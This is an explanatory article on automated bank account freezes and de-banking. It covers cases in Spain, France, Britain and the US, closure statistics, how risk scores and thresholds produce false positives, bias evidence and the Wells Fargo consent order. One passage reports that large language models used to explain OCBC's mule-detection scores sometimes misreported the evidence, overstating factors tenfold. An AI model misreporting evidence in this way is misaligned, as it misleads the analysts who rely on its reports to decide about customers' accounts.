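# Automated Account Freezes and De-banking: How Automated Decisions Can Be Appealed, Reviewed and Reversed

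## What account freezes and de-banking are

Banks use software to monitor customers' accounts for signs of fraud, money laundering and terrorist financing. When the software marks an account as suspicious, the bank may freeze it, which stops the customer from using any of the money in it, or close it, which ends the relationship. De-banking is the common name for closing or refusing accounts because the bank sees the customer as a risk. Some of these customers have done nothing wrong. Bankers use the term "false positives" for legitimate customers or payments that a monitoring system flags as suspicious.

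*False Positives* (2025) opens with two such customers. The podcast came from a six-month investigation by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions. Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian, ran a small remittance business in Valencia, Spain, through which people sent money abroad. His bank blocked the accounts he used for it and never told him why, the reporter Naiara Bellio wrote in AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* He moved to another bank, which froze his new accounts almost at once. Andrade fought for two years, and after months of asking he learned that the new bank had recorded his money transfers as currency exchange. Banks treat currency exchange as high-risk, an expert told the reporters, and the label might have repeatedly triggered the automated screening.

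Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France, was in the Olympic Village as a chaplain for the 2024 Paris Olympics when he discovered that his mosque's bank had closed its account. The bank gave no explanation. The French interior ministry told him there were other cases. In the Bladi.net article *French Mosques Allege Discriminatory Bank Account Closures, Seek Government Intervention*, the council of mosques of the Rhône region said "dozens" of mosques and donors had lost accounts. A national Muslim council suspected that cash from Friday and Ramadan collections had triggered the closures, according to *French Muslim Council Condemns ’Discriminatory’ Closure of Mosque Bank Accounts*, but this was a guess from outside the banks.

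AlgorithmWatch tried but failed to find out whether software decided either case. Andrade's original bank at first denied using AI to close accounts. The reporters then obtained compliance documents showing that the bank used automated systems to detect unusual operations that might be money laundering or terrorist financing. When confronted with this, the bank said that algorithms did play a part in its decisions, but that a person always had the final say.

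Both answers could be true but incomplete. Many monitoring systems apply simple rules, such as "flag any currency-exchange business that takes in more than a set amount of cash". A bank with such a system can deny using AI even though software selects the customers its staff investigate. If a bank says that a person has the final say, an outsider still can't tell whether that person studied the file for a day or clicked through it in a minute. It is also unclear how the wrong label at Andrade's new bank was assigned. The software may have worked as designed after an employee entered the label by mistake, or a program may have assigned the wrong label itself. The customer sees only a card that no longer works and can't tell which happened.

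Banks that use machine learning often use it in the middle of the process. The French banking supervisor, the ACPR (2025), told a workshop for financial technology firms that its most common use in anti-money-laundering work was ranking alerts, so that banks can drop those with a low probability of being real. The ACPR (2026) also listed customer scoring and more targeted transaction monitoring among the uses. With this kind of ranking, the software determines which customers an investigator reviews and the investigator decides what happens to them, so both contribute to an account closure.

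### Fraud, money laundering and the accounts in between

Banks run two kinds of monitoring, based on opposite assumptions about the customer. In payment-fraud monitoring, the bank presumes that the customer is the victim. It checks each payment as it happens to see whether someone is impersonating the customer or tricking them into paying. The bank has to decide within seconds because stolen money is hard to recover once it has moved.

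Anti-money-laundering monitoring checks whether the customer may be an offender. It searches weeks or months of activity for patterns such as large cash deposits, transfers among many strangers, or turnover that does not fit what the customer told the bank about the business. The law requires banks to do this, and AlgorithmWatch notes that fines for failing at it have run into billions. If staff conclude that the activity behind an alert is suspicious, the bank must send the authorities a suspicious activity report. The report is confidential, and secrecy rules commonly prevent the bank from telling the customer about it. Filing a report requires only suspicion, not proof, and does not by itself determine whether the customer keeps the account.

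Both kinds of monitoring apply to mule accounts, which are used to receive stolen money and pass it on, with or without the owner's knowledge. French officials call these "rebound" accounts. For its *Report on the prevention of the use of rebound accounts* (2025), the supervisor ACPR studied French accounts that had received suspected scam proceeds in 2022 and 2023. Such a transfer involves a victim, whom the sending bank wants to protect, and a suspected recipient, who may be a gang member, a student who rented out a login, or someone who sold a sofa to a buyer who paid with stolen money.

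A bank that suspects something can place a hold, freeze the account or close it. A hold stops one payment or deposit and leaves the rest of the account usable. A freeze stops everything in the account, including rent payments and the wages of anyone the customer employs. A closure ends the relationship, and the customer usually learns of it by letter. Anthony (2025), a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, told the European Parliament that customers typically get 30 days to move their money and little or no explanation. A freeze does harm sooner than a closure with notice, but the bank can lift it the same day.

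Writers on these cases use the terms inconsistently. AlgorithmWatch variously describes Andrade's accounts as blocked, frozen and closed. British regulators use "suspension" for a freeze and "termination" for a closure.

### Two meanings of de-banking

In politics, "de-banking" usually means excluding a customer because of their views or line of business. The best-known British case is that of Nigel Farage, who now leads the political party Reform UK. The Signal (2024) recounted that the private bank Coutts closed his accounts in 2023 after finding that his values did "not align with the bank’s". The bank's chief executive resigned, and the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, about account closures.

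For *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), the FCA asked 34 banks and payment firms for data covering July 2022 to June 2023. The firms reported four account closures and four further complaints in which they had recorded the expression of political or other opinions as the reason. The FCA followed up on each one and concluded that the primary reason was something else, in most cases the customer's behaviour, such as racist language towards staff. It wrote that the information so far did not suggest that firms had closed accounts over lawfully expressed political views.

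This finding rests on what the firms said about their own motives. They supplied the data in a hurry, and its gaps and inconsistencies led the FCA to publish ranges instead of averages. The regulator promised more work "to be sure". The law firm A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* summarises the follow-up, which again found no evidence of political closures but had data that was "limited or unclear". Firms also used "reputational risk" in varying ways as a ground for refusing or closing accounts, so the term could cover many motives.

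American regulators have examined banks' files in much more depth. Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review* explains that Executive Order 14331, which President Trump signed in August 2025, directs regulators to identify institutions whose policies encouraged de-banking over political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities, and to remedy past cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest. The OCC (2025) published preliminary findings that December, which Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called a "nothing burger". Banking Dive reported his view that the agency had found extra scrutiny for certain industries but no denial of service.

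The rules for supervisors changed next. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) announced that the agency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) would no longer criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk, roughly the risk of bad publicity unconnected with the bank's financial or operational condition. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It binds the two agencies, and the FDIC (2026) noted that it places no obligations on banks. The Federal Reserve had proposed similar limits on itself in February, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

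The OCC's full report followed on 14 October 2026, after a review of nearly 100,000 complaints and some 420,000 pages of bank documents. In *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the agency said that all nine banks had had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services over customers' beliefs or lawful business. This time there were refusals, several of which Brown (2026) lists in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*. PNC declined a credit line to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away abortion-rights organisations and a gun-rights organisation. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused services to a conservative retailer, and its employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics.

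So Levitin's objection to the preliminary findings does not fully apply to the final report. But the OCC conceded that it could not say how common such refusals were, and not every case it described showed that politics had caused the refusal. The altered records at JPMorgan are also relevant to the British finding, because a regulator that asks firms for their reasons gets the reasons the firms chose to write down.

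The dispute is still unresolved. The OCC is considering further rules for the largest banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has pledged to pursue de-banking, but the limits of its authority could restrict that campaign, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*. Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the OCC's report.

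In the PNC and JPMorgan cases, people raised the objection or edited the file. Automated monitoring is mainly involved in the other kind of de-banking, in which a bank excludes a customer because it fears they might be laundering money or committing fraud. Regulators often call this de-risking. The European Banking Authority ranked unwarranted de-risking third among the problems facing EU consumers, after fraud and indebtedness (O'Donoghue, 2025, *Debanking is a 'top 3' issue for EU consumers, EBA says*). De-risking can affect whole categories of customers at once. In Spain, where Andrade lost his accounts, the central bank and the anti-money-laundering authority updated their recommendations in June 2025, advising banks not to exclude entire groups without analysing the risk each individual presents (Banco de España, 2025, *Banking restrictions to prevent money laundering*).

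The two meanings overlap in practice. The OCC accepted that anti-money-laundering duties can justify turning a customer away, but warned that a bank could use them as a "pretext". A mosque may lose its account because it triggered a rule about cash or because an employee dislikes mosques, and it can't tell which from a letter that gives no reasons.

### How many customers lose their accounts

The best public series on risk-driven closures comes from Britain, where firms tell the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) each year how many customer relationships they ended mainly for financial-crime reasons. The FCA has released the figures in response to freedom-of-information requests, most recently in *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026).

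| Reporting year | Customer relationships ended for financial-crime reasons |
|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 45,091 |
| 2017/18 | 72,699 |
| 2018/19 | 189,801 |
| 2019/20 | 229,350 |
| 2020/21 | 340,133 |
| 2021/22 | 343,350 |
| 2022/23 | 317,290 |
| 2023/24 | 408,218 |
| 2024/25 | 453,230 |

That is a tenfold rise, to more than 1,200 customers a day. The starting figure is less reliable, however, because the FCA said in an earlier reply that firms compiled their first returns on a "best endeavour" basis while still building systems to count exits. Measured from 2017/18, the rise is a little over sixfold.

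These figures do not show how many of the exits began with an automated alert or how many were mistakes. The total includes real fraudsters, willing mules and people who cheated on benefits. It could grow because crime grew, banks became more cautious or banks got better at counting. It leaves out customers whose accounts a bank froze for three months and then released. About 243 firms supplied the figures up to 2023/24, but the FCA is not allowed to publish them firm by firm, so outsiders cannot check whether the banks that automate most also close the most accounts. The FCA does not routinely count closures of all kinds.

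Banks say they close few accounts, and only after a person has reviewed the case. The available figures mostly support the first claim. In the FCA's 2023 data, the middle half of firms closed between 0.2% and 3.4% of their personal accounts in a year and froze between 0.1% and 2.3%, and many of those accounts were dormant. Closure rates were higher for business accounts, at 1% to 6.9%. When customers in Algeria complained of mass closures, the French banking group BPCE replied that its subsidiary there had closed a few dozen accounts out of 40,000 individual customers, or about one in a thousand, according to the news aggregator Orishas Finance. But a low closure rate is not evidence of a low error rate, because a bank that closes one account in a thousand could still be wrong about most of the customers whose accounts it closes.

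Jacques Sudre, chief compliance officer of La Banque Postale, told AlgorithmWatch that between 17,000 and 20,000 people in Paris alone assess compliance alerts for the banks, and argued that they protect customers and keep errors down. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told the same reporters that an investigator who clears a customer may have to answer for it if a money laundering case surfaces later, so investigators "choose to err on the safe side".

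## How a risk score leads to a frozen account

Software usually picks out a customer from thousands or millions of others before an investigator opens that customer's file. It collects data about an account or a payment, turns the data into a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Software or staff then sort the alerts and decide which customers' accounts to restrict. Of these steps, the threshold matters most to innocent customers because it determines how many of them the bank will disturb to catch one more criminal.

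### From data to alert

*Your bank’s AI just blocked your payment* (The Conversation, 2026), by a former financial-services data scientist, explains that a bank's software takes less than 200 milliseconds to decide what to do with a payment at a shop till. The software extracts dozens of details, such as the type of shop, the location, the time of day and how the amount compares with the customer's recent average. A model trained on millions of past payments uses these to estimate the probability of fraud. If the probability crosses a threshold, the software blocks the payment or sends it for review, and no employee looks at a payment before the software blocks it at the till.

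Scoring a whole account takes more data. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the system that their employer, the Singapore bank OCBC, uses to find mule accounts. The system computes 280 features for each customer from transactions, onboarding records, device data and watchlists, over periods of 7 to 180 days. One feature compares the past week's incoming money with the account's longer-term level. Others compare money in with money out, since mules pass on most of what they receive.

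Some of the features OCBC uses to score customers reflect earlier suspicion, such as police orders against the customer or dealings with people named in a suspicious activity report. A customer's score can therefore rise because they once paid someone the bank reported, even if that person was never charged.

Many banks still use simple rules, which let staff see exactly why a rule flagged a customer. But a careful money mule can stay under every limit, and an honest shopkeeper may exceed one in a busy week. A machine-learned model instead combines many weak signs. OCBC's model consists of decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it.

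Other models also use the customer's connections. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) used five years of Indian retail banking records and linked accounts that shared an address, a postcode or a counterparty. The model found 337 of 373 known mules in a test set, compared with 222 for the best tree-based model without those links. The drawback is that a customer's score now depends partly on what their neighbours and trading partners do.

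### From alert to action

Fraud teams often use two score thresholds. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies a system in which software approves payments that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the higher one and sends the rest to an analyst. Money-laundering alerts normally go to a human analyst. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst decides whether the alert has an innocent explanation, calls for continued monitoring or should become a case for deeper investigation.

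Deng used three sets of past transactions (online purchases, European card payments and bitcoin transfers) to test when a bank has enough evidence to let software act alone. Automatic approval was acceptable only if at most 2% of the approved payments were fraudulent, or 0.1% for the card payments. Automatic blocking was acceptable only if at most 5% of the blocked payments were legitimate. With simulated audits as evidence, automatic approval met its limit in all three data sets, but automatic blocking did so only in the bitcoin data, where crime was most common. In one sample period of the online purchases, software could approve 2,777 of 3,267 payments and block none, so the other 490 went to analysts. A bank may therefore have enough evidence to approve payments automatically but not to block them.

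At OCBC, a model assigns risk scores to 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. Trained analysts make the final decision with the help of short explanations, in which a large language model describes the ten strongest reasons behind each score. Analysts said these explanations made triage easier. But in tests, all three candidate language models sometimes misreported the evidence, and some errors overstated a factor's weight tenfold. OCBC responded by giving the language model stricter instructions and adding periodic staff checks.

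Money laundering investigators usually have time for this kind of work. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites a 60-day reporting window and describes real-time detection as almost unnecessary for banks. It also warns that aggressive automation without human validation can increase a bank's risk of fines.

Instant payments leave far less time for review. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, which handled about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025. A Brazilian bank can hold a suspicious outgoing payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In the simulator, the payment goes through if no analyst has reached it by then.

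### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

Suppose a system screens 10 million accounts in a month, of which 10,000 (1 in 1,000) are fraudulent and 9,990,000 are legitimate. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The second column of figures shows the results if it wrongly flags only 0.1%.

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
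|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 47% |

Even if the system wrongly flags only 1% of innocent customers (a 1% false-alarm rate), eleven out of twelve flagged customers are innocent. If it caught all 10,000 criminals, the share of flagged customers who are criminals would still rise only to about 9%. The false-alarm rate matters much more because innocent customers outnumber criminals 999 to 1.

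Writers use "false-positive rate" both for the share of legitimate customers that a system flags (1% here) and for the share of its alerts that are wrong (92% here). *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) repeats another paper's claim that a machine-learning system had false positives below 3%, compared with more than 95% for rule-based systems. The comparison is of little use unless both percentages measure the same rate.

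OCBC's analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as money mules, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, but the number that analysts rejected fell from roughly 82 to 33. These results come from live use, but they cover only one month at one bank, and the bank's own analysts judged the alerts after seeing the software's explanations. OCBC gets this precision by acting only on very high scores, and in a test on past cases the model missed about one known mule in five.

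In Ahmad and Deodhar's data, 2.6% of accounts were mules. Of the accounts their model flagged, 83% were mules, and it wrongly flagged 68 of 13,737 legitimate accounts, or 0.5%. If only 1 account in 1,000 were a mule and the error rates stayed the same, about 15% of flagged accounts would be mules. The labels are also uncertain, because mules whom investigators never caught are labelled as legitimate customers.

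BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, used artificial data modelled on Britain and covering 1.8 million accounts. In the data, 1% of accounts and 0.04% of payments were criminal, which experts judged realistic. Simulated banks that flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts found 44% of the criminal ones. Since they flagged about as many accounts as were criminal, roughly 56% of the flagged accounts belonged to innocent customers.

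Fraud is rarer still among individual payments. In Brazil, banks accepted fraud claims on 0.0056% of Pix transfers in 2025, or about 1 in 18,000, excluding unreported fraud. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulation, about 6% of the payments that a fairly accurate system sent to analysts were the fraud it was looking for.

| System | Evidence | Share of flags that were right | How common the crime was |
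|---|---|---|---|
| OCBC's model (Zhang and colleagues) | Live alerts | 89% | Not known |
| OCBC's earlier rules (Zhang and colleagues) | Live alerts | 61% | Not known |
| Mule model (Ahmad and Deodhar) | Past Indian bank records | 83% | 2.6% of accounts |
| Banks working alone (BIS Innovation Hub) | Artificial data | about 44% | 1% of accounts |
| Pix payment model (Zeimarani and colleagues) | Simulation | about 6% | 0.0056% of payments |

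The systems differ too much to rank, but in the three with known precision and base rates, precision is lower where the base rate is lower. Precision also depends on how many of the highest-scoring accounts a bank freezes. In Ahmad and Deodhar's test, one tree-based model was correct for 99 of its 100 highest-scoring accounts but for only about 56% of its top 500. A bank using that model would have wrongly frozen 1 account if it froze the top 100, and about 220 if it froze the top 500.

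### Where to set the threshold

A formula gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an account is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of freezing a legitimate account (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a fraudulent one (a false negative). Assume correct decisions cost nothing.

If the bank freezes the account, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Freezing is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

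p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank €2,000 and a wrongful freeze costs it €20 in staff time and correspondence. The threshold for freezing an account is then a fraud probability of 20 / 2,020, or about 1%. On these figures, the bank should freeze an account even if the customer is 98% likely to be innocent. If the cost of a wrongful freeze also includes €500 for the harm to a customer who can't pay rent or wages, the threshold rises to 520 / 2,520, or about 21%.

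In the earlier example, the two thresholds lead to opposite decisions. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a flagged account has about an 8% chance of being fraudulent. A bank that counts only its own costs would freeze all 108,900 flagged accounts, preventing €18 million of fraud and spending about €2 million on wrongful freezes. Innocent customers would suffer another €50 million of harm. If the bank also counted that harm, it would look for more evidence before freezing any account. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of fraud would be 47%, and both thresholds would justify freezing.

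The formula leaves a lot out. A freeze may come too late to save the money, and €500 is too low for a business that misses its payroll. The formula also requires a score that works as a probability, so that about 80 of every 100 accounts with a score of 0.8 are mules. OCBC adjusts its scores to achieve this. Among high-scoring cases, the predicted and observed shares of mules differed by about two percentage points on average, but the bank could check this only on cases that somebody had reviewed.

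OCBC, like Ahmad and Deodhar, chose its threshold by maximising the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision with the share of criminals caught. F1 gives a wrongly flagged customer and a missed mule equal weight, so neither threshold takes into account how much harm each mistake does or who bears it. OCBC also wanted a number of alerts that its analysts could handle. These are sensible ways to choose which files to read, but F1 has no particular justification as a test for freezing someone's wages.

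Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that wrongly blocking a payment does harm worth 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. If a missed fraud costs the full amount, it then makes sense to block a payment of 1,975 reais, the average size of an accepted fraud claim, when the probability of fraud is above about 4%. With a good model, the harm from wrongful blocks was small compared with the fraud losses. The weakest model they tested ranked a random fraudulent payment above a random legitimate one only about 70% of the time. When the simulated system used that model to block payments automatically, it refused about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days. The combined cost of fraud and wrongful blocks was nearly eight times the money at stake, so blocking no payments would have been much cheaper.

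### What each mistake costs the bank

In payment fraud, the bank's strongest reason to act early is how quickly the money leaves. In a Brazilian central bank case that Zeimarani and colleagues used, mules forwarded the money two to four minutes after receiving it. The gang moved 863,000 reais from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims. A bank that waits for a customer's explanation may find the account empty, so some argue for freezing the account first and questioning the customer afterwards. That argument is much stronger for money that arrived a minute ago than for a laundering pattern that took months to emerge.

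Liability for scam losses adds to the pressure on banks to freeze accounts. Under British rules that took effect in October 2024, banks had to reimburse most customers who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's bank and the recipient's bank each paid half. Victims had often borne the loss themselves before then, so the rules gave the recipient's bank a direct financial reason to restrict a suspected mule's account.

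The lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that a bank's logged alerts and review decisions may affect US lawsuits over the exploitation of older customers, because they are evidence of what the bank knew before it released a payment. These records may count against the bank, though they could help it if it reviewed the alert properly. A more sensitive detector produces more alerts that the bank may later be accused of ignoring, and restricting the customer's account is an easy way to avoid that accusation.

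The main threat banks face over money laundering is punishment for weak controls. Dutch News' *More Dutch banks are not taking money laundering seriously* (2018) reported that the Dutch bank ING paid €775 million to settle with prosecutors. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) found that such settlements, and pressure from the central bank as supervisor, pushed banks into strict checks that did not match the actual risk. Reports of unusual transactions rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. Banks put their yearly compliance costs at about €1.6 billion in 2024, up from €1.16 billion in 2021. The Court of Audit could not establish whether these efforts prevented or detected more laundering, because the authorities did not evaluate the results.

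Banks face few comparable penalties for restricting the wrong person's account. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told AlgorithmWatch that banks drop thousands of legitimate accounts because they would rather deal with displeased customers than face a reprimand. Other insiders told its reporters that banks are often unable or unwilling to correct their algorithms' mistakes. These claims come from interviews rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the banks' incentives.

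The expense of investigators gives banks one strong reason to reduce false positives. The eight banks in the Dutch audit employed the equivalent of 13,000 full-time staff to combat money laundering in 2024. OCBC built its model largely so that three analysts would waste less time. This incentive protects customers as long as staff must examine each alert before the bank acts. If software can restrain a customer without a review, a false positive costs the bank very little unless the customer complains. Automation is therefore a risk as well as a saving for the Dutch banks, which expect to cut about 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work, according to Dutch News (2026).

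### Which customers banks flag more often

The best recent evidence on unequal treatment also comes from the Dutch audit. The full text, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Netherlands Court of Audit), examined 217 reports that banks filed on suspicion of money laundering. In 61.8% of them the person had a foreign-sounding surname, usually one associated with the Middle East or Eastern Europe. This was out of proportion to the share of people with a migration background in the Netherlands.

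The auditors called this a possible sign of discrimination but also gave other possible explanations. For example, migrant workers may be victims of labour exploitation more often, and some countries are on official risk lists. The auditors could not determine whether such factors explained the whole difference. A report can also start with an employee's suspicion, so the figure is weak evidence about software in particular.

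Interviews with customers suggested that banks' checks depended on more than risk. Restaurants and bars are a high-risk sector because they handle a lot of cash, yet 70% of the 149 owners the auditors interviewed said their bank had not checked them. Mosques reported repeated questions, even about transactions that involved neither cash nor foreign transfers. Catholic and Protestant churches did not report this. According to a government memo in the audit, one bank told a mosque that it could not possibly have collected so much money after a prayer, then declined the mosque board's invitation to come and watch.

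Banks can flag some groups more than others even when no employee is prejudiced and the model leaves out ethnicity. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks* reports that Medy van der Laan, who chaired the Dutch banking association, told a newspaper that the law requires banks to investigate transactions with countries on high-risk lists, which include Turkey and Syria. She said people with family there therefore face more checks. OCBC leaves gender and ethnicity out of its model but includes age, country of domicile and where money is sent. Age was the strongest single feature, and the model flagged older customers disproportionately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit. If so, some of the flags would be correct, but the paper does not report error rates by age.

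Raising the alert threshold can widen the relative gap between groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) tested this on American census data, using a system that flags anyone who matches enough attributes on a list. The most exposed group matched 3.7 attributes on average and the least exposed matched 1.5. With the threshold at three matches, the system flagged 70% of the first group and 17% of the second, a ratio of about four. At seven matches it flagged only 8% of the first group, but that was more than 100 times the rate in the second, so nearly all the remaining false alerts fell on the first group. The data did not come from a bank, so the size of the effect at a real bank is unknown.

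Dutch banks have begun to address discrimination. Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025) reported that ING apologised in May 2025 for the way it questioned customers during its checks. In earlier government research, one person in ten said they had experienced discrimination by a bank. The Dutch central bank's *Integriteitstoezicht in Beeld 2026* (2026) reported that most banks used to define discrimination too narrowly, but that their definitions, staff training and communication had clearly improved.

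Those steps may make the questions more polite and the staff more careful, but they don't show how often banks wrongly flag people in each group. Calculating that requires knowing which reports were mistaken, and the Dutch authorities can't say how many of the reports they receive relate to money laundering.

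## Choosing between a hold, a freeze and a closure

A bank that acts on an alert must also decide how much of the customer's money to restrain. That choice can matter more to an innocent customer than whether the alert was right, because a hold usually leaves them money for rent and a freeze doesn't.

### From a text message to a fraud database

Banks have roughly seven ways to restrain a customer, listed here from mildest to harshest.

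| Restraint | What it prevents | Cost to an innocent customer | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation request | Payments by an impersonator | A minute or two | There is nothing to undo |
| Delay | Money leaving before anyone can check | A late payment | Yes, but a missed deadline stays missed |
| Hold on one item | Use of the suspect sum | Loss of that sum for a while | Yes, by releasing the sum |
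| Block on debits | Any money leaving the account | No money for rent or food, though wages still arrive | Yes, within a day, but late fees and missed bills remain |
| Freeze of all accounts | Use of any account at that bank | The same, with no second account to fall back on | Yes, with the same lasting damage |
| Closure | Any further use of the bank | A search for a new bank, and wages and bills to redirect | Only if the bank agrees to reopen the account |
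| Entry in a shared fraud database | A fraudster starting again elsewhere | Suspicion or refusal at other banks | Only if other banks also act on the correction |

A block on debits counts as a freeze, because the customer can't use any of the money in the account. A full block also rejects incoming payments. Indian courts call a hold on one sum a "lien" and often call a block on a whole account a "debit freeze".

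A confirmation request works well against a thief with a stolen card, who can't answer a message sent to the owner's phone, but badly when a scammer has talked the customer into paying, because the customer will confirm. To address this, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), has proposed letting customers choose a trusted person who would have to approve, within one hour, any transfer above a limit the customer sets, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly*. The draft rules would also give customers a "Stop Switch" to block outgoing payments. The switch would exempt recurring payments, and a bank could make the same exemption when it imposes a block, so that rent and loan instalments still go out. The bank would have to limit the exemption to payments the customer set up well before the alert, or a fraudster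 could use it.

The ranking is only approximate, because a hold on a large sum can do more harm than a freeze of a nearly empty account. *Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi whose bank placed a hold of more than ₹1.35 million on two of its accounts without notice. Bank staff said vaguely that the police in Mumbai had requested the hold over a fraud complaint, and gave the firm an officer's contact details.

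Shared databases, such as Britain's Cifas, are the hardest restraint to undo because the information leaves the bank. By June 2026, Indian banks and authorities had shared details of 3.29 million mule accounts through a national suspect registry, according to figures cited in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026). *Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud*, a note by the law firm AMLEGALS, describes a May 2026 agreement to share registry data that would strengthen AI detection systems such as MuleHunter AI. An entry made after one bank's alert could therefore help trigger an alert at another. The owner may have done nothing wrong, since the RBI's draft definition of a mule account also covered accounts used "unknowingly", as EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) noted.

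### How Wells Fargo froze a million customers' money

According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, spent years using the harsher restraints when a milder one might have been enough. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

From at least 2011 to October 2016, a bank's automated fraud detection system flagged suspect deposit accounts for employees to review. When the bank believed, largely on that basis, that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts. Customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it. The freezes affected more than one million customers, and remediation totaled more than $160 million. The order required the bank to pay at least $150 to each customer or group of joint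 owners.

Many customers therefore suffered both a freeze and a closure. In a filing quoted by Banking Dive, Wells Fargo referred to "freezing (and, in many cases, closing)" accounts after it detected suspected fraud "by third parties or account holders". Some of the million customers were presumably fraudsters, while others had merely received a deposit from one. The order doesn't give the number in each group, so it can't be used to work out how often the bank restricted an innocent customer's account.

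Carrier Management (2017) published a Reuters review of complaints about Wells Fargo in the regulator's database. One customer wrote that they had moved money into their mother's current account the day before she died. They said the fraud department had locked the account for almost three months and her mortgage was close to foreclosure. Victims of identity theft complained that the bank had closed their accounts and refused to reopen them or open new ones. Reuters could not confirm the details because the complaints were anonymous.

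In its order, the CFPB wrote that the system identified accounts "for employee review", which suggests that software did not lock a million accounts by itself. The CFPB's press release blamed "a faulty automated filter’s determination" for the freezes, but the order did not call the system faulty. The CFPB did not report how long employees spent on each account or how often they disagreed with the software.

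The harm happened even though a person was involved in the process, at least on paper. More careful reviewers might have cleared more of the deposits, but when reviewers agreed that a deposit looked fraudulent, the bank usually froze everything. A better filter would not have changed that response either. For future cases, the CFPB's specific rule on freezes required the bank to use a lesser restraint where it could, rather than more accurate software or more reviewers.

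### The rule and its exception

The CFPB relied on the Consumer Financial Protection Act's general ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The bureau concluded that the freezes met this test. It applied the same law in 2022 to Bank of America's automated freezes of unemployment benefits.

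When Wells Fargo suspected that a deposit was fraudulent, the order required it to place a hold on that item, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, if the lesser restraint was reasonable under the circumstances and sufficient to prevent further fraud. The order expressly allowed the bank to block all debits, or all debits and credits, when this was "reasonable and appropriate" to protect the bank, its customers or payment systems from fraud.

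This left a lot to the bank's judgement, because the CFPB did not define "sufficient", set a time limit for full blocks or require staff to record why a hold would not be enough. The rule covered only suspicious deposits, so it did not apply to a customer whose outgoing payments looked like money laundering. Wells Fargo had begun using lesser restraints before the order.

The order is no longer in force. Wells Fargo (2025) announced its termination on 28 January 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* reported that the regulator's page listed it as "expired/terminated/dismissed". Its maximum term of three years meant it would have ended by 20 December 2025 anyway. The order bound only one bank, but it remains useful as evidence of how a regulator applied the ban on unfair practices, which did not end with the order.

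### Whether a partial hold lets a fraudster empty the rest

One objection to lesser restraints is that a fraudster who sees a hold on one deposit will withdraw the rest of the balance. How serious this is depends on who owns that money.

Suppose a customer pays in a bad cheque for €800 and also has €1,500 of wages in the account. A hold on the €800 protects the bank from a loss on the cheque, and the wages belong to the customer even if the customer knew the cheque was bad. If the customer has already spent part of the €800, the bank can hold the amount spent from the remaining balance.

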